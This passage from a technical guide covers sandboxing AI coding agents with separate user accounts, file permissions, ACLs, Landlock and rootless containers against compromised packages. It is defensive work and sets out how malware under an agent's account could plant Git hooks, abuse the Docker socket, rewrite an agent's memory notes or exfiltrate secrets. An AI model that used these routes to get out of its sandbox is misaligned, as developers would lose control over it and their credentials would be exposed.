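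A firewall rule that matches on the agent's UID can miss some of the agent's traffic. Some programs always run as root, whoever starts them, so the firewall counts their traffic as root's. According to the nftables wiki, the network test `ping` is usually one of these. The match also works only for packets that the machine itself generates, not for those it forwards, according to the CentOS Linux documentation for iptables. Docker containers normally sit on a virtual network whose traffic the host forwards, so the rule would miss them. This is another reason to keep the agent out of the `docker` group.

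On Windows, OpenAI runs Codex's commands under separate user accounts so that the firewall can block their network traffic. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that ran commands under the developer's own account and set environment variables that pointed network tools to a dead address. Any program could ignore the variables and open a connection directly. The Windows firewall could have blocked the traffic, but it could not distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's. So OpenAI created two accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and blocked all outgoing traffic from the first. This setup requires administrator rights, but OpenAI describes it as the preferred mode in its documentation.

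Unlike Illuminated Computing, OpenAI wanted the agent to be able to read whatever the developer can, so the set-up program gives both Windows accounts read access to the developer's profile folder. The firewall keeps an offline command from sending secrets out, but the account doesn't stop the command from reading them. If the developer allows network access for a package install, a malicious script may be able to read secrets and send them out.

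### Differences on macOS

File permissions work much the same way on macOS, and a closed home directory keeps out other accounts there too. Switching accounts is harder. macOS combines Unix with a system called Mach. *Alcoholless* (Suda, 2026), a talk about a tool that runs Mac programs under a second account, points out that Unix permissions don't control Mach's mechanisms. The command `sudo -u` changes the UID but leaves the process attached to the developer's desktop session. In Suda's example, using `sudo -u` to open TextEdit as the sandbox user opens it as the developer instead.

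If code in the agent's account can get macOS to start programs as the developer, it can probably also bypass the file permissions. McCanna's instructions and *Running Claude Code as yourself* use plain `sudo -u` on the Mac. Alcoholless instead runs `su` from within `sudo`, which switches the session fully without requiring a password each time.

To share files, Alcoholless copies the current folder to the second account, runs the command there, then lists the changes and asks for confirmation before copying them back. This is less work than keeping two Git clones, but the copy includes any `.env` file in the folder.

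The agent's credentials need some extra setup on macOS, which keeps each account's passwords in a keychain that unlocks when the user logs in. The agent can't unlock the developer's keychain, but its own also stays locked if nobody has logged in to its account. The script in *Running Claude Code as yourself* gets the password for the agent's keychain from the developer's keychain and unlocks the agent's before starting Claude Code. With Alcoholless, the user has to log in to the second account's desktop once to set up Claude Code.

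Programs with windows are the biggest obstacle to using a separate account. macOS ties windows to whoever owns the login session, so a second account can't run the iPhone simulator or an ordinary browser while the developer is logged in, according to Code of Honor's *Sandboxing all the way down*. The author's tool, sandvault, runs the simulator and a windowless browser outside the agent's account and lets the agent control them over a network connection. The browser starts with a blank profile, so it has none of the developer's logins. But if a full browser such as Chrome runs under the developer's UID, the agent might be able to read the developer's files through it, because the browser can open local files.

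## Why are file permissions too coarse for sharing a project with an agent?

Illuminated Computing's agent works on its own copies of the projects, so the two accounts don't have to share files. Many developers would rather have the agent work in the folder they already have open in their editor, where each sees the other's changes immediately. Unix permissions allow this, but they offer few ways to specify what one account may do with another's files.

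### Nine bits per file

A file has separate read, write and execute bits for its owner, its group and everyone else, according to the Linux manual's *INODE(7)*. People usually write these nine bits as three digits, adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. Mode 640 lets the owner read and write, lets the group read, and gives everyone else no access. On a directory, read permission allows listing the names in it, write allows adding, renaming and removing names, and execute, also called search permission, allows reaching what is inside.

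A file has one owner and one group. If a developer wanted the agent to read a file, two colleagues to edit it and no one else to have access, the group would have to give the agent read-only access and the colleagues write access.

Permission bits also grant access to accounts rather than to individual programs, so if the agent's test runner can write its results to a folder, a malicious dependency that the tests import can write there too.

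### A folder shared through a group

Suppose the developer's account is `dev`, the agent's is `agent`, and both belong to a group called `devteam`. The folder `/srv/shop` belongs to `dev` and `devteam` and has mode 775, so both accounts can create files in it. The agent now creates `cart.js`.

When a program creates a file, it requests a mode from the kernel, usually 666, which lets everyone read and write the file. The kernel then removes the permissions listed in the process's umask, which each process inherits from its parent. The typical umask is 022, according to the Linux manual's *umask(2)*. It removes write permission from the group and from everyone else, so 666 becomes 644 and `dev` can read `cart.js` but not edit it. A umask of 002 removes write permission only from everyone else, giving 664.

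That helps only if the file's group is `devteam`. On Linux, a new file normally gets the primary group of the account that created it, and many distributions give each account its own private group. `cart.js` would then belong to the group `agent`, which `dev` isn't in. The command `chmod g+s /srv/shop` sets the directory's setgid bit, which makes new files there take the directory's group. New subdirectories get the bit as well.

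| Agent's umask | setgid on the folder | Resulting file | What `dev` can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 022 | No | `rw-r--r--`, group `agent` | Read |
| 002 | No | `rw-rw-r--`, group `agent` | Read |
| 022 | Yes | `rw-r--r--`, group `devteam` | Read |
| 002 | Yes | `rw-rw-r--`, group `devteam` | Read and write |

Both accounts need the right umask. The bioinfo-guidelines recommend the same two settings for shared folders and warn about files created by any user whose umask differs.

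On macOS, new files take the folder's group without a setgid bit, but changing the umask needs more care. In The Eclectic Light Company's *How umask determines permissions* (2025), a new folder in Documents belongs to the group `staff`, whose members can read it but not write to it. Ordinary Mac accounts are all in `staff`, so a umask of 002 makes new files writable by every local user who can get through the folders above them.

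ApostropheCMS's *How to be more productive with Claude Code, part 1* describes a working version of the group set-up on a home media server. Two accounts, `human` and `ai`, share a `devteam` group and a setgid folder, `/srv/workspace`. Both use umask 007, so new files have mode 660 and accounts outside the group can't read them. Files in their home directories get the same mode but belong to each account's private group, so no other account gains access. Claude Code runs as `ai` with permission prompts off. The developer reviews, commits and pushes as `human`, whose GitHub credentials `ai` can't read.

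This arrangement needs maintenance. The author finds that `npm install` "sometimes makes strange permissions choices" and recommends resetting the project's owner and group afterwards with `chmod -R human:devteam .`. But `chmod` changes only modes, so the author must mean `chown`. Even after `chown`, the other account can't read or write a file with mode 600, and `human` needs root rights to take ownership of files that `ai` owns. `chmod -R g+rwX .` fixes the modes of one's own files, but it also gives the group read and write access to every private file among them, including `.env`.

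Which account runs npm matters more for protection against a compromised package. In this recipe, `human` runs it, so if npm still runs install scripts, a malicious one starts in the account that holds the GitHub credentials, before the agent has touched the package. ApostropheCMS considers only a less direct attack, in which a hacked module gets Claude Code to send out source code or the Claude API key. Running `npm install` as `ai` would keep install scripts out of the `human` account. The developer would then have to run the project as `ai` too, because the malware may not run until a program imports it.

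### Programs that choose their own modes

A umask can only remove permissions, so if a program creates a file with mode 600, no umask will make it readable to the other account. Files easily end up with this mode because many programs save a file by writing a temporary one and renaming it, and the usual functions for creating temporary files make them private. In a bug discussion for the programming language Go (2019), a developer explained that part of Go's own tooling had accidentally started creating files with mode 600 this way.

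A Mac user who tried the group method with Claude Code had similar trouble. Claude Code's Write tool, which creates files directly instead of through a shell command, ignored the umask in version 2.0.69. The other account sometimes couldn't use the new files until the user repaired them with `sudo`. That version predates January 2026, so current releases may behave differently.

Other programs give too much access to their files. OSV's vulnerability report *CVE-2026-41686* concerns the memory tool in Anthropic's TypeScript SDK, a library for building programs on Claude. The tool requested permissions of 666 for files and 777 for folders, so only the umask limited access. With the usual umask, any local account could read the agent's stored notes. With the looser umask in many Docker images, any account could also rewrite the notes and so influence what the model did later. OpenClaw, an open-source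 AI agent, let other local users read its session transcripts before version 2026.2.17, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33572* (2026). Those transcripts can contain secrets that a command has printed.

Temporary folders have also caused problems between accounts. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) fixed a bug in how Claude Code separated users' temporary directories, which had caused permission conflicts on shared machines. But from version 2.1.59 until 2.1.128, the `/copy` command wrote Claude's reply to a fixed path, `/tmp/claude/response.md`, which Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) classes as information disclosure. For a developer who runs agents under both accounts, the main risk is that malware in the agent's account could read replies leaked from the developer's own sessions.

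### Why the agent can delete a file it can't read

Suppose `dev` keeps a database password in `/srv/shop/.env` and gives the file mode 600. Malware in the agent's account can't open it. But deleting or renaming a file requires write permission on its directory, not on the file. The group can write to `/srv/shop`, so the malware can delete `.env`, or rename it and create a new one in its place.

The replacement could do more harm than the deletion. It could point the application to the attacker's database server, and the developer's next test would send its data there. If the developer notices that the password is missing and types it into the new file, the malware can read the password because the file belongs to `agent`.

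The sticky bit is the traditional remedy. In a directory with this bit set, only a file's owner, the directory's owner or a privileged process can rename or delete the file. GNU's *Structure of File Mode Bits* gives `/tmp` as the common example, and the macOS manual's *STICKY(7)* describes the same rule. After `chmod +t /srv/shop`, the agent can no longer remove the developer's `.env`.

The agent also can't remove or rename any other file that `dev` owns in that folder. Tools that save by renaming a new file over the old one will fail, and so will Git when it has to replace the developer's files while switching branches. The agent may be able to edit `package.json` with one tool but not with another.

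The sticky bit also protects only the directory it is set on, because new subdirectories don't inherit it as they do setgid. If the agent created a directory, it owns that directory and can delete anything in it. In ApostropheCMS's set-up, `ai` can also write to the parent folder, `/srv/workspace`, so malware running as `ai` could rename a whole project and put another in its place, even if the project folder had the sticky bit. Keeping `.env` outside the shared folder is simpler than relying on the sticky bit.

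### Access control lists on Linux

An access control list (ACL) can give permissions to named users and groups beyond a file's one owner and one group, with entries such as `user:agent:rwx`. A directory can have a default ACL, which new files and subdirectories inherit. The kernel ignores the umask in such a directory, so sharing no longer depends on every program starting with the right umask.

According to the Linux manual page *acl(5)* (Gruenbacher, 2002), the kernel checks the entries for the file's owner first, then named users, then groups, and last everyone else, and it stops at the first category that matches. If `agent` has a named entry without write permission, belonging to a group with write permission doesn't give it write access.

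With ACLs, a developer can share a project inside their own home directory. To reach `/home/dev/code/shop`, the agent needs search permission on `/home/dev` and `/home/dev/code`. It still can't list the contents of those two folders, but the home directory no longer protects carelessly created files inside it. The agent can read any file whose path it knows or guesses, if the file's mode and the other folders on the path give everyone access. SSH keys normally have mode 600, so they stay safe. A `.env` file in another project, created under umask 022, has mode 644, so the agent may be able to read it. A shared folder outside the home directory, such as `/srv/shop`, avoids the problem.

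Linux ACLs also contain a mask, which limits the permissions of named users and all groups, but not those of the file's owner or everyone else. Once a file has a mask, the group digit of its mode shows the mask, and changing that digit with `chmod` changes the mask. The standard's working group accepted this complication so that older programs, which use only the nine permission bits, would still work as expected.

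Inherited permissions fail because of the mask. Suppose the default ACL on `/srv/shop` gives `dev` and `agent` full access, and the agent creates two files, one with a requested mode of 666 and one with 600. The kernel copies the default ACL to each file, then removes any permissions not in the requested mode from the owner's entry, the mask and the entry for everyone else.

| | Requested mode 666 | Requested mode 600 |
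|---|---|---|
| Inherited entry for `dev` | `rwx` | `rwx` |
| Mask after creation | `rw-` | `---` |
| What `dev` can do | Read and write | Nothing |

The file with mode 600 still has the entry for `dev`, but the entry has no effect. The developer can't fix this without root, because only a file's owner or root can change its mode. If the agent runs `chmod g+rw` on the file, the mask becomes `rw-` and the developer regains access.

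Programs with other fixed modes cause partial failures. ROOT, a data analysis program from the physics laboratory CERN, always requested mode 644 for new files. Fons explains in *Root does not respect default ACL?* that its developers chose this before ACLs existed, so that only the owner could change a file. In a folder with a default ACL, the middle 4 limits the mask to reading, so colleagues named in the ACL can open the file but not edit it.

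The ACL mask helps protect secrets. If `dev` creates a `.env` file with mode 600, the agent cannot read it, despite the inherited entry. A recursive `chmod g+rw` meant to repair source files would make it readable to the agent, as it would in a group set-up.

Default ACLs also apply only when a program creates a file. The `mv` command preserves a file's existing ACL, so a file the developer moves into the folder doesn't get the folder's permissions.

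### Access control lists on macOS

ACLs on macOS have no mask. The kernel checks the entries first and falls back on the mode bits only if the entries don't settle the request. If a file has mode 600 and an inherited entry that lets `dev` read and write it, `dev` can do both.

The Mac user who had trouble with the Write tool switched to ACLs and found them more reliable. Each shared folder gets two entries that new files inherit, one for the agent's account and one for the user's own. A script also adds search permission on the parent folders. The entries can be much more specific than on Linux, with separate rights for adding, changing and deleting files and for altering their attributes.

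The drawback is that `chmod 600 .env` no longer stops the agent from reading the file. This set-up applies the agent's entry to everything already in the project, and that entry grants access whatever the file's mode. A Mac developer has to remove the entry from `.env` or keep the secret somewhere else.

### Git's ownership check

Even when the permissions are right, Git may refuse to work in a shared folder. Since version 2.35.2, it stops with the error "detected dubious ownership" if another account owns the repository, as Atlassian's *Git command returns fatal error* explains. A repository can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain points, such as before a commit, and settings that start programs. Without the check, someone could prepare a repository that runs their code under the account of whoever uses Git in it.

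Git's developers acknowledged in the commit message that the check is "obviously incompatible with the concept of shared repositories". They added a `safe.directory` setting where users list the repositories they trust. Git ignores this setting in a repository's own configuration, so that configuration can't exempt the repository from the check.

In the example, `dev` owns `/srv/shop`, so the agent needs the exception but the developer, who is the one at risk, doesn't. Git compares owners and doesn't check who else can write to the repository. If the agent can write to the `.git` folder through the group, malware running as the agent can plant a hook there, and the developer's next commit will run it with the developer's rights. In the ApostropheCMS setup, the developer commits as `human`, so a planted hook could reach the GitHub credentials that the second account was supposed to protect.

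### Separate clones, mounts and path rules

The developer can avoid these problems by giving each account its own clone, showing the agent only part of the file system through mounts, or keeping one account and restricting individual processes to certain paths. Landlock, a security module in the Linux kernel, restricts processes this way.

| | Where the agent works | Who owns new files | `.env` in the project |
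|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clones | In its own copy | Each account, in its own copy | Absent if Git excludes it |
| Mount-based view | In the developer's folder, inside a sandbox | Depends on how the sandbox maps user IDs | Visible unless the sandbox covers it |
| Landlock | In the developer's folder, under the developer's account | The developer | Readable if the whole folder is |

Separate clones need no shared group, ACL or special umask. But when cloning on the same disk, Git may save time and space by creating hard links, which are second names for the same file, instead of copying. In Git versions without the fix, if `dev` cloned the agent's repository this way, some files in the new clone still belonged to `agent`, and malware could rewrite them at any time. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-32020* (2024) lists the fixed versions as 2.45.1 and updates to six older series. Schindelin's *Merge branch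 'ownership-checks-in-local-clones'* describes a related flaw in which symbolic links in the source repository could make Git hard-link other user-readable files into the clone. Cloning with `--no-local` makes Git copy the data through its normal transfer protocol.

A bind mount makes a host folder visible at a chosen path inside a sandbox. Anything the developer doesn't mount is missing from the sandbox, so the developer doesn't have to loosen the home directory's permissions for the agent. The mounted files are the same files as on the host, with the same owners and modes.

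Rules about paths protect against malware only if the kernel enforces them. OpenClaw has a library that checks the file paths its own code uses, but a package that opens files itself bypasses these checks. OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* states that the library is not a sandbox.

Landlock lets an ordinary process restrict itself without administrator rights, and the kernel enforces the restrictions (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). The process first lists the kinds of access to control, such as reading, writing, creating and removing files. Landlock then denies all of these except where a rule allows them for a particular file or folder. Any process that the restricted process starts afterwards inherits the restrictions, and none of these processes can remove them, only add more.

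A small launcher could use this for `npm install`. Before starting npm, it would allow reading and executing files under `/usr`, reading the system settings npm needs, and full access to `/srv/shop` and an empty temporary folder. An install script could not read `~/.ssh` or write to `~/.zshrc`, even though its UID matches the owner of both. New files would belong to the developer, so neither the umask nor Git's ownership check would cause problems.

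Landlock also separates rights that the mode bits combine. A rule can let a process write to existing files in a folder but not remove them, or create new files but not read existing ones. However, a rule for a folder covers everything below it, and another rule in the same set can't remove any of that access. A launcher that allows reading in `/srv/shop` can't exclude `/srv/shop/.env`. It would have to allow `src`, `tests` and `package.json` individually instead of the whole folder. Salaün recommends placing rules this far down the tree where possible, but an agent couldn't then add a new folder at the top of the project.

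Landlock can't currently restrict `chmod` or `chown`. If malware runs under the developer's UID, Landlock can stop it from reading a private key outside the permitted folders, but the malware can still change the key's mode so that other accounts can read it, or lock the developer out of their own files. Running the agent under a separate account prevents both, because the malware then doesn't own those files. Landlock works well with a separate account because it only adds restrictions to the ordinary permission check. For the same reason, Landlock can't make a file with mode 600 readable to another account.

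Salaün recommends that programs use whatever Landlock protection the running kernel supports, so the same launcher may provide weaker protection on an older kernel. Landlock couldn't block connections to Unix sockets with a path in the file system until version 9 of its interface. On an earlier kernel, a malicious package under Landlock could still become root through the Docker socket if the developer belongs to the `docker` group. Landlock's network rules apply to port numbers, so a launcher can allow port 443 for downloads from npm but can't limit connections to npm's servers.

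## What does a container hide that a user account leaves visible?

A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have their own file tree, process list and network. The developer's home directory isn't in that tree unless someone puts it there, so malware that tries to open the developer's SSH key normally gets the error "No such file or directory". If the agent runs in a separate user account instead, the kernel returns "Permission denied".

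Host files that aren't mounted into a container are absent from it, so their permissions don't matter. This hides files that a separate user account could still read, such as the host's world-readable configuration and the logs that other programs leave in `/tmp`. The developer has to get a short list of mounted folders right instead of thousands of permission bits. The list is easier to check, but one wrong entry can expose everything.

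### From the command to the first process

The usual commands are `docker run` and `podman run`. Podman is much like Docker but needs no daemon running as root. Both commands prepare the container in several steps before starting anything in it.

A container starts from an image, a packed file tree that usually contains a small Linux distribution and some tools. Podman downloads the image if it isn't already on the machine. The image is third-party software, so it deserves the same caution as a package. Its files become the container's root folder, so an install script that looks for `~/.aws/credentials` searches the image's home folder and normally finds nothing. Podman also creates a few files itself, including `/etc/hosts`. By default it bases that file on the host's version, so any internal server names listed there remain visible.

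Containers also use namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of the system. Docker explains that processes in a container can't see those on the host or in other containers. A malicious package in the container therefore can't kill the developer's other programs or read tokens from their environment variables. The container also starts with its own environment variables, so it doesn't receive a token that the developer has exported in a terminal unless they pass it in.

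A container's network namespace blocks some connections that file permissions can't. Inside the container, `localhost` means the container itself, so a development database that listens only on the host's `localhost` is normally out of reach. Services that listen on all of the host's addresses may still be reachable, and Podman adds the name `host.containers.internal` to help programs find the host. Outgoing internet connections work as usual.

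The container program then bind-mounts the host folders that the developer has chosen. Code in the container can change the real files in these folders unless the mount is read-only.

Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, such as loading kernel modules or configuring the network. Docker removes all but a short list of them by default, so a process that runs as root in the container can't load a module or mount a disk. Removing capabilities adds little protection when a program runs as an ordinary user, which already lacks these powers, but many images run everything as root. Docker warns that its default capabilities and mounts may not fully isolate a container, especially in combination with a kernel flaw.

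Seccomp, a system-call filter, limits which system calls processes can make to the kernel. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls. Some of these give access to things that namespaces don't separate, such as the kernel's keyring, which stores keys and passwords. Others have a history of security flaws. The filter blocks `io_uring`, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because attackers could exploit flaws in it to break out of containers. It now also blocks the sockets through which programs use the kernel's cryptographic functions, because a 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-31431, let code in a container gain privileges there. An ordinary user account has no such filter by default, so malware running in it can try these calls.

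Control groups (cgroups) limit memory, processor time and the number of processes. They stop one container from bringing down the machine but, as Docker points out, they don't protect any data. A process limit would have confined the LiteLLM malware's runaway copies to the container, although the crash they caused led to the malware's discovery.

### Which account is root in a container?

In a rootless container, which an ordinary user starts without administrator rights, a user namespace also translates user IDs. The file `/etc/subuid` gives each account a range of extra host IDs, called subordinate IDs, for this purpose. For a developer with UID 1000, the line might be `dev:100000:65536`, which means 65,536 IDs starting at 100000. A message on Podman's mailing list shows the resulting translation table, which any process in the container can read:

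```
0     1000      1
1   100000  65536
```

Each line gives the first container ID, the first host ID and the number of IDs mapped. Container UID 0, which is root, maps to host UID 1000, the developer. Every other container UID *n* maps to host UID 100000 + *n* − 1, so container UID 1000 maps to host UID 100999.

When converting a UID in a rootless container to a host UID, it is easy to forget to subtract one after adding the start of the range. Red Hat's *Understanding user namespaces with rootless containers* uses a range that starts at 10000 and says container UID 1001 becomes 11001, but its own file listing shows 11000.

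Root in a rootless container therefore has only an ordinary user's access to the host's files. Even if the developer mounted the host's `/etc`, root in the container couldn't read the password hashes in `/etc/shadow`, because that file belongs to the host's root. Files whose owner has no counterpart in the container appear to belong to `nobody`, UID 65534, according to another Red Hat article. Code in the container has only the access to these files that their permissions give everyone.

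By default, Docker doesn't translate user IDs. Root in the container is root on the host, with fewer capabilities, and container UID 1000 is host UID 1000. Docker has an optional feature that maps root in the container to an ordinary host ID.

### Project files with the wrong owner

User ID translation causes trouble when the developer mounts a project. Many images run their programs as an ordinary user with UID 1000, such as `node` in the official Node.js image. On the host, the developer's files also belong to UID 1000. In a rootless container, however, those files appear to belong to root, while `node` corresponds to host UID 100999. With the usual permissions, an agent running as `node` can read the project but can't edit it.

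Even when a mounted folder is open to everyone, the developer can be locked out of new files that the container creates there. In an example from Podman's troubleshooting guide, a process with UID 2003 inside the container creates a file with mode 600. On the host, the file belongs to UID 102002, and the developer who started the container can't open it. The developer can take ownership by running `chown 0:0` on the file through `podman unshare`, which runs commands in the developer's own user namespace, where the developer counts as root.

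Running the agent as container root would avoid the mismatch, because container root maps to the developer's account on the host, but Claude Code won't skip its permission prompts when it runs as root. Podman's `--userns=keep-id` option instead maps the developer to the same UID inside and outside the container.

| Container UID | Host UID by default | Host UID with `keep-id` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 1000 (the developer) | 100000 |
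| 999 | 100998 | 100999 |
| 1000 | 100999 | 1000 (the developer) |
| 1001 | 101000 | 101000 |

With `keep-id`, an agent that runs as UID 1000 can edit the project, and its new files belong to the developer. Root in the container maps to host UID 100000, which owns none of the developer's files. If the developer's host UID isn't 1000, `keep-id:uid=1000,gid=1000` maps the developer to the image's user.

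Two other modes, `nomap` and `auto`, leave the developer's UID out of the container. Red Hat's *Understanding rootless Podman's user namespace modes* tests all the modes on one mounted file. A process in the container could change the file under the default mode and `keep-id`. Under `nomap` and `auto`, the file appeared to belong to `nobody`, and the process could not change it. Podman can make mounted files writable by changing their owner to a subordinate ID, but according to the article, they then become difficult to manage. `nomap` and `auto` are better suited to a tool that only reads a project than to an agent that edits it.

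With normal Docker, developers usually build an image whose user has the same UID as their own account on the host. The scripts in the guide *Sandboxing Claude Code in a Long-Lived Container in MacOS* pass this UID to the image build and rebuild the image if the UID changes.

### A container inside the agent's own account

According to Red Hat, malware that breaks out of a rootless container gets no more rights than the user who started the container. If that user is the developer, the malware can steal the developer's SSH keys, browser profile and all other projects without root access.

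If the agent's restricted account starts the container, malware that breaks out gets only that account's permissions and still can't open the developer's home directory. A kernel flaw that gives the attacker root on the host would defeat both the container and the account restrictions.

The second account also protects against mistakes, which are probably more common than breakouts. A rootless Podman that runs as `agent` can't give a container more access than `agent` has. If someone mounts `/home/dev` by accident, the 0700 permissions still block code in the container. In a normal Docker installation, the daemon runs as root. It would mount the same folder, and root in the container could read all of it.

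The agent's account needs its own range of subordinate IDs. A Podman tutorial gives the first user 100000 to 165535 and starts the second at 165536. If the ranges overlap, one user's containers may be able to tamper with the other's. Only root can edit the file that assigns these ranges. Podman should also be run from a proper login session. Switching accounts with `su` may not create one, but logging in through SSH to `localhost` does.

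### One project and one command

The following command starts Claude Code in a rootless container with a single project. The account `agent` runs it, and `agent-image` stands for an image that contains Node.js, Git, Claude Code and an ordinary user called `node` with UID 1000.

```
podman run --rm -it \
  --userns=keep-id:uid=1000,gid=1000 --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop=all --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
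  --memory=4g --pids-limit=1000 \
  -v agent-config:/home/node/.claude \
  -e CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR=/home/node/.claude \
  -v /home/agent/shop:/workspace -w /workspace \
  agent-image claude
```

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--rm` | Deletes the container and any changes outside the mounts when it stops |
| `--userns`, `--user` | Run the agent as `node` and make its new project files belong to `agent` |
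| `--cap-drop=all` | Removes every capability, including the default ones |
| `no-new-privileges` | Prevents programs such as `sudo` from gaining rights |
| `--memory`, `--pids-limit` | Limit memory and the number of processes |
| `-v agent-config:…`, `-e …` | Keep the agent's login and settings in a named volume, which is storage that Podman manages |
| `-v /home/agent/shop:…`, `-w …` | Mount the project, the only host folder the developer has chosen, and start there |

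The command has no processor limit because ordinary users can't always set one. On Fedora and other systems with SELinux, an additional access control system, the project mount usually needs the suffix `:Z`. The command uses the full project path because `$PWD`, which appears in many published examples, mounts whatever folder the terminal is in, and that is sometimes the home directory.

A stricter Docker example from Anthropic mounts the code read-only, makes the rest of the container's filesystem read-only too, and removes all network access except a connection to a proxy. This setup suits an agent that reviews code, but an ordinary `npm install` would fail because npm couldn't create `node_modules` or contact the registry directly.

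A compromised package that runs in the Podman container would get these results:

| Payload action | Result |
|---|---|
| Read secrets | Fails outside the container; works for the project and the agent's own login |
| Send them out | Works, because the network is open |
| Republish itself | Fails unless the project or an environment variable contains a publishing token |
| Plant files that run later | Works in the project and the settings volume; anything else disappears with the container |
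| Start a background service | Works only until the container stops |
| Delete files | Limited to the project copy and the settings volume |

The fifth row shows the biggest improvement over a separate account alone. A background process in the agent's account can keep running after the agent has finished, but when a container's first process ends, the kernel kills all the others in its process namespace, so the TanStack worm's service would have ended with the session. The LiteLLM malware's attempt to install a systemd service would have failed because a container image normally doesn't run systemd.

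Malware can send data out of this container as easily as it could without one, so secrets have to be kept out of the container. The Nx malware got its token from GitHub's command-line tool, which would not have been logged in here. But if the project contained a `.env` file, the malware could have read it and sent it to a server the attacker chose.

These results follow from how the kernel works. The Docker, Podman and Anthropic guides describe the mechanisms but don't report tests with real package malware. Unit 42 came closer to such a test when it observed the TanStack payload on a Kubernetes cluster, but this showed only that the malware searched its container for credentials as usual.

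Research on other kinds of agents also suggests that configuration is the weak point. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four general-purpose agents similar to OpenClaw. Several protections failed, and running the agents securely required detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. The paper viewed NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent in a sandbox, more favourably than designs that leave some tools outside. It didn't cover coding agents or compromised packages, so its results support the general point about configuration but not the individual rows in the table.

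### Mounts that undo the protection

Mounting the developer's home directory in the container exposes almost everything the container would otherwise hide. If the developer starts the container with `keep-id`, the agent runs with the developer's UID and can read even a private key with mode 600. A read-only mount stops malware from changing `~/.zshrc` or deleting files, but not from stealing secrets.

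A mount can also hide a single file. Anthropic lists files to keep out of a container, including `~/.git-credentials`, `~/.kube/config`, `~/.docker/config.json`, `.npmrc` and private keys. Some of these may be inside the project. If the developer can't move a `.env` file out of the project, they can mount an empty file over it, for example with `-v /home/agent/empty:/workspace/.env:ro`. Code in the container can then read only the empty file, and it can't uncover the original without the capability to change mounts.

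In the macOS guide, mounts added for convenience expose files that the container would otherwise hide. The guide gives the agent a Git worktree, a second working folder for the same repository, so that a mistaken `rm -rf` can't destroy the developer's working files. But the container also gets the original `.git` folder, a GitHub token, the settings of GitHub's command-line tool and the developer's whole `~/.claude` folder. The text describes the GitHub settings as read-only, but the command mounts them writable. Malware could copy the token, delete the repository's history or plant a Git hook that runs on the Mac at the developer's next commit.

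The guide acknowledges most of this and calls the set-up a "blast-radius reduction tool, not a containment tool for actively malicious code". That description fits these mounts, but containers can provide stronger isolation. A separate clone would make the shared `.git` folder unnecessary, and a named volume could hold a separate Claude Code login.

Developers often mount the Docker socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, into the container so that an agent can start a test database or build an image. This gives the agent the same access as adding it to the `docker` group. Malware can then use the Docker daemon to start a second container with the host's files mounted and none of the first container's restrictions.

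Mounting the Docker socket read-only doesn't help, because this protects only the socket's entry in the file system, not the requests sent through it. Anthropic's strict example mounts its proxy socket read-only and still sends all traffic through it. The daemon can also accept requests over the network, and Docker warns that containers may reach the daemon's address even when a firewall blocks other machines. A socket from rootless Podman or Docker is less dangerous because it gives malware only the rights of the account that runs Podman or Docker, which is another reason to run them under the agent's account.

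An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) is a program that keeps unlocked SSH keys in memory and signs login requests for other programs. If the developer mounts its socket in the container, malware can't copy the keys, but it can use them to log in to servers or push to repositories for as long as it can reach the socket. A password on the key file doesn't prevent this, because the developer has already typed it.

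cspace's *Firewall & Security*, the documentation of a tool for running coding agents in containers, rules out SSH agent access and uses HTTPS with a GitHub token for all Git operations. Malware can copy a token and use it later from another computer, which it can't do with a key in an SSH agent. On the other hand, the developer can limit a token to one repository and give it an expiry date, while an SSH agent usually offers keys that open much more. Some editors forward the SSH agent to a container without being asked. Running `ssh-add -l` in the container lists any keys that are available there.

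### The example dev container for Claude Code

A development container, or dev container, is a container that an editor such as VS Code builds from a description in the project's `.devcontainer` folder. The developer edits files in the usual window, but the terminal, build tools and Claude Code run in the container. If the developer types `npm install` in that terminal, the install scripts run there too. In ApostropheCMS's two-account setup, those scripts ran under the developer's own account.

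Anthropic's *Development containers* describes an example with a configuration file, a recipe for the image and a firewall script. The configuration, *Claude Code Sandbox*, mounts the project at `/workspace`, runs as the ordinary user `node` and stores Claude Code's login in a separate volume for each project. It mounts neither the home directory nor the Docker socket. For a developer who has been running the agent directly on the host, this setup is a large improvement for little work.

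It is looser than the Podman command in other respects, since it sets no memory or process limits and keeps Docker's default capabilities. It also requests `NET_ADMIN` and `NET_RAW` for the firewall script, although Docker grants `NET_RAW` by default. The user `node` can run only that script as root, so malware can't simply switch the firewall off. cspace's container requests the same two capabilities but gives its user passwordless `sudo` for every command, which would normally allow malware to rewrite the firewall rules. Anthropic notes that developers who control the network another way can leave out both the script and the capabilities.

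With a normal Docker installation, the example also lacks the ID translation that a rootless container provides, so malware that became root inside the container and then broke out would be root on the host. On a Mac, the malware would first reach the Linux virtual machine in which Docker runs.

Anthropic warns that when permission prompts are turned off, a malicious project can steal anything inside a dev container, including Claude Code's login, and advises using dev containers only with trusted repositories. That advice is of limited help against compromised packages, which usually reach developers through repositories they have good reason to trust. Anthropic's more useful advice is to keep SSH keys and cloud credentials out of the container, and to use tokens that expire soon or work for only one repository.

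The container's configuration is stored in the project's `.devcontainer` folder, which the agent can write to. A malicious package could add the developer's home directory to the list of mounts, and the change would take effect at the next rebuild. Developers should review changes to the folder before they rebuild, or mount it read-only.

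## Do the sandboxes built into coding agents make containers unnecessary?

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each include a sandbox that needs no container image or runtime. The agent runs on the host with the developer's own tools, and the operating system restricts the commands the agent starts. These sandboxes are good at keeping a malicious install script from changing or deleting files outside the project. With their usual settings, they are much worse at hiding secrets, which a container keeps hidden unless somebody mounts them.

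### Bubblewrap and Seatbelt

On Linux, most of these sandboxes use bubblewrap (`bwrap`), a small program that relies on the same namespaces as a container. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, it starts with an empty file tree held in memory. Its options then fill the tree, mostly by bind-mounting host folders, so the confined program can use the compilers and libraries already on the machine. The tree disappears when the last process in it exits.

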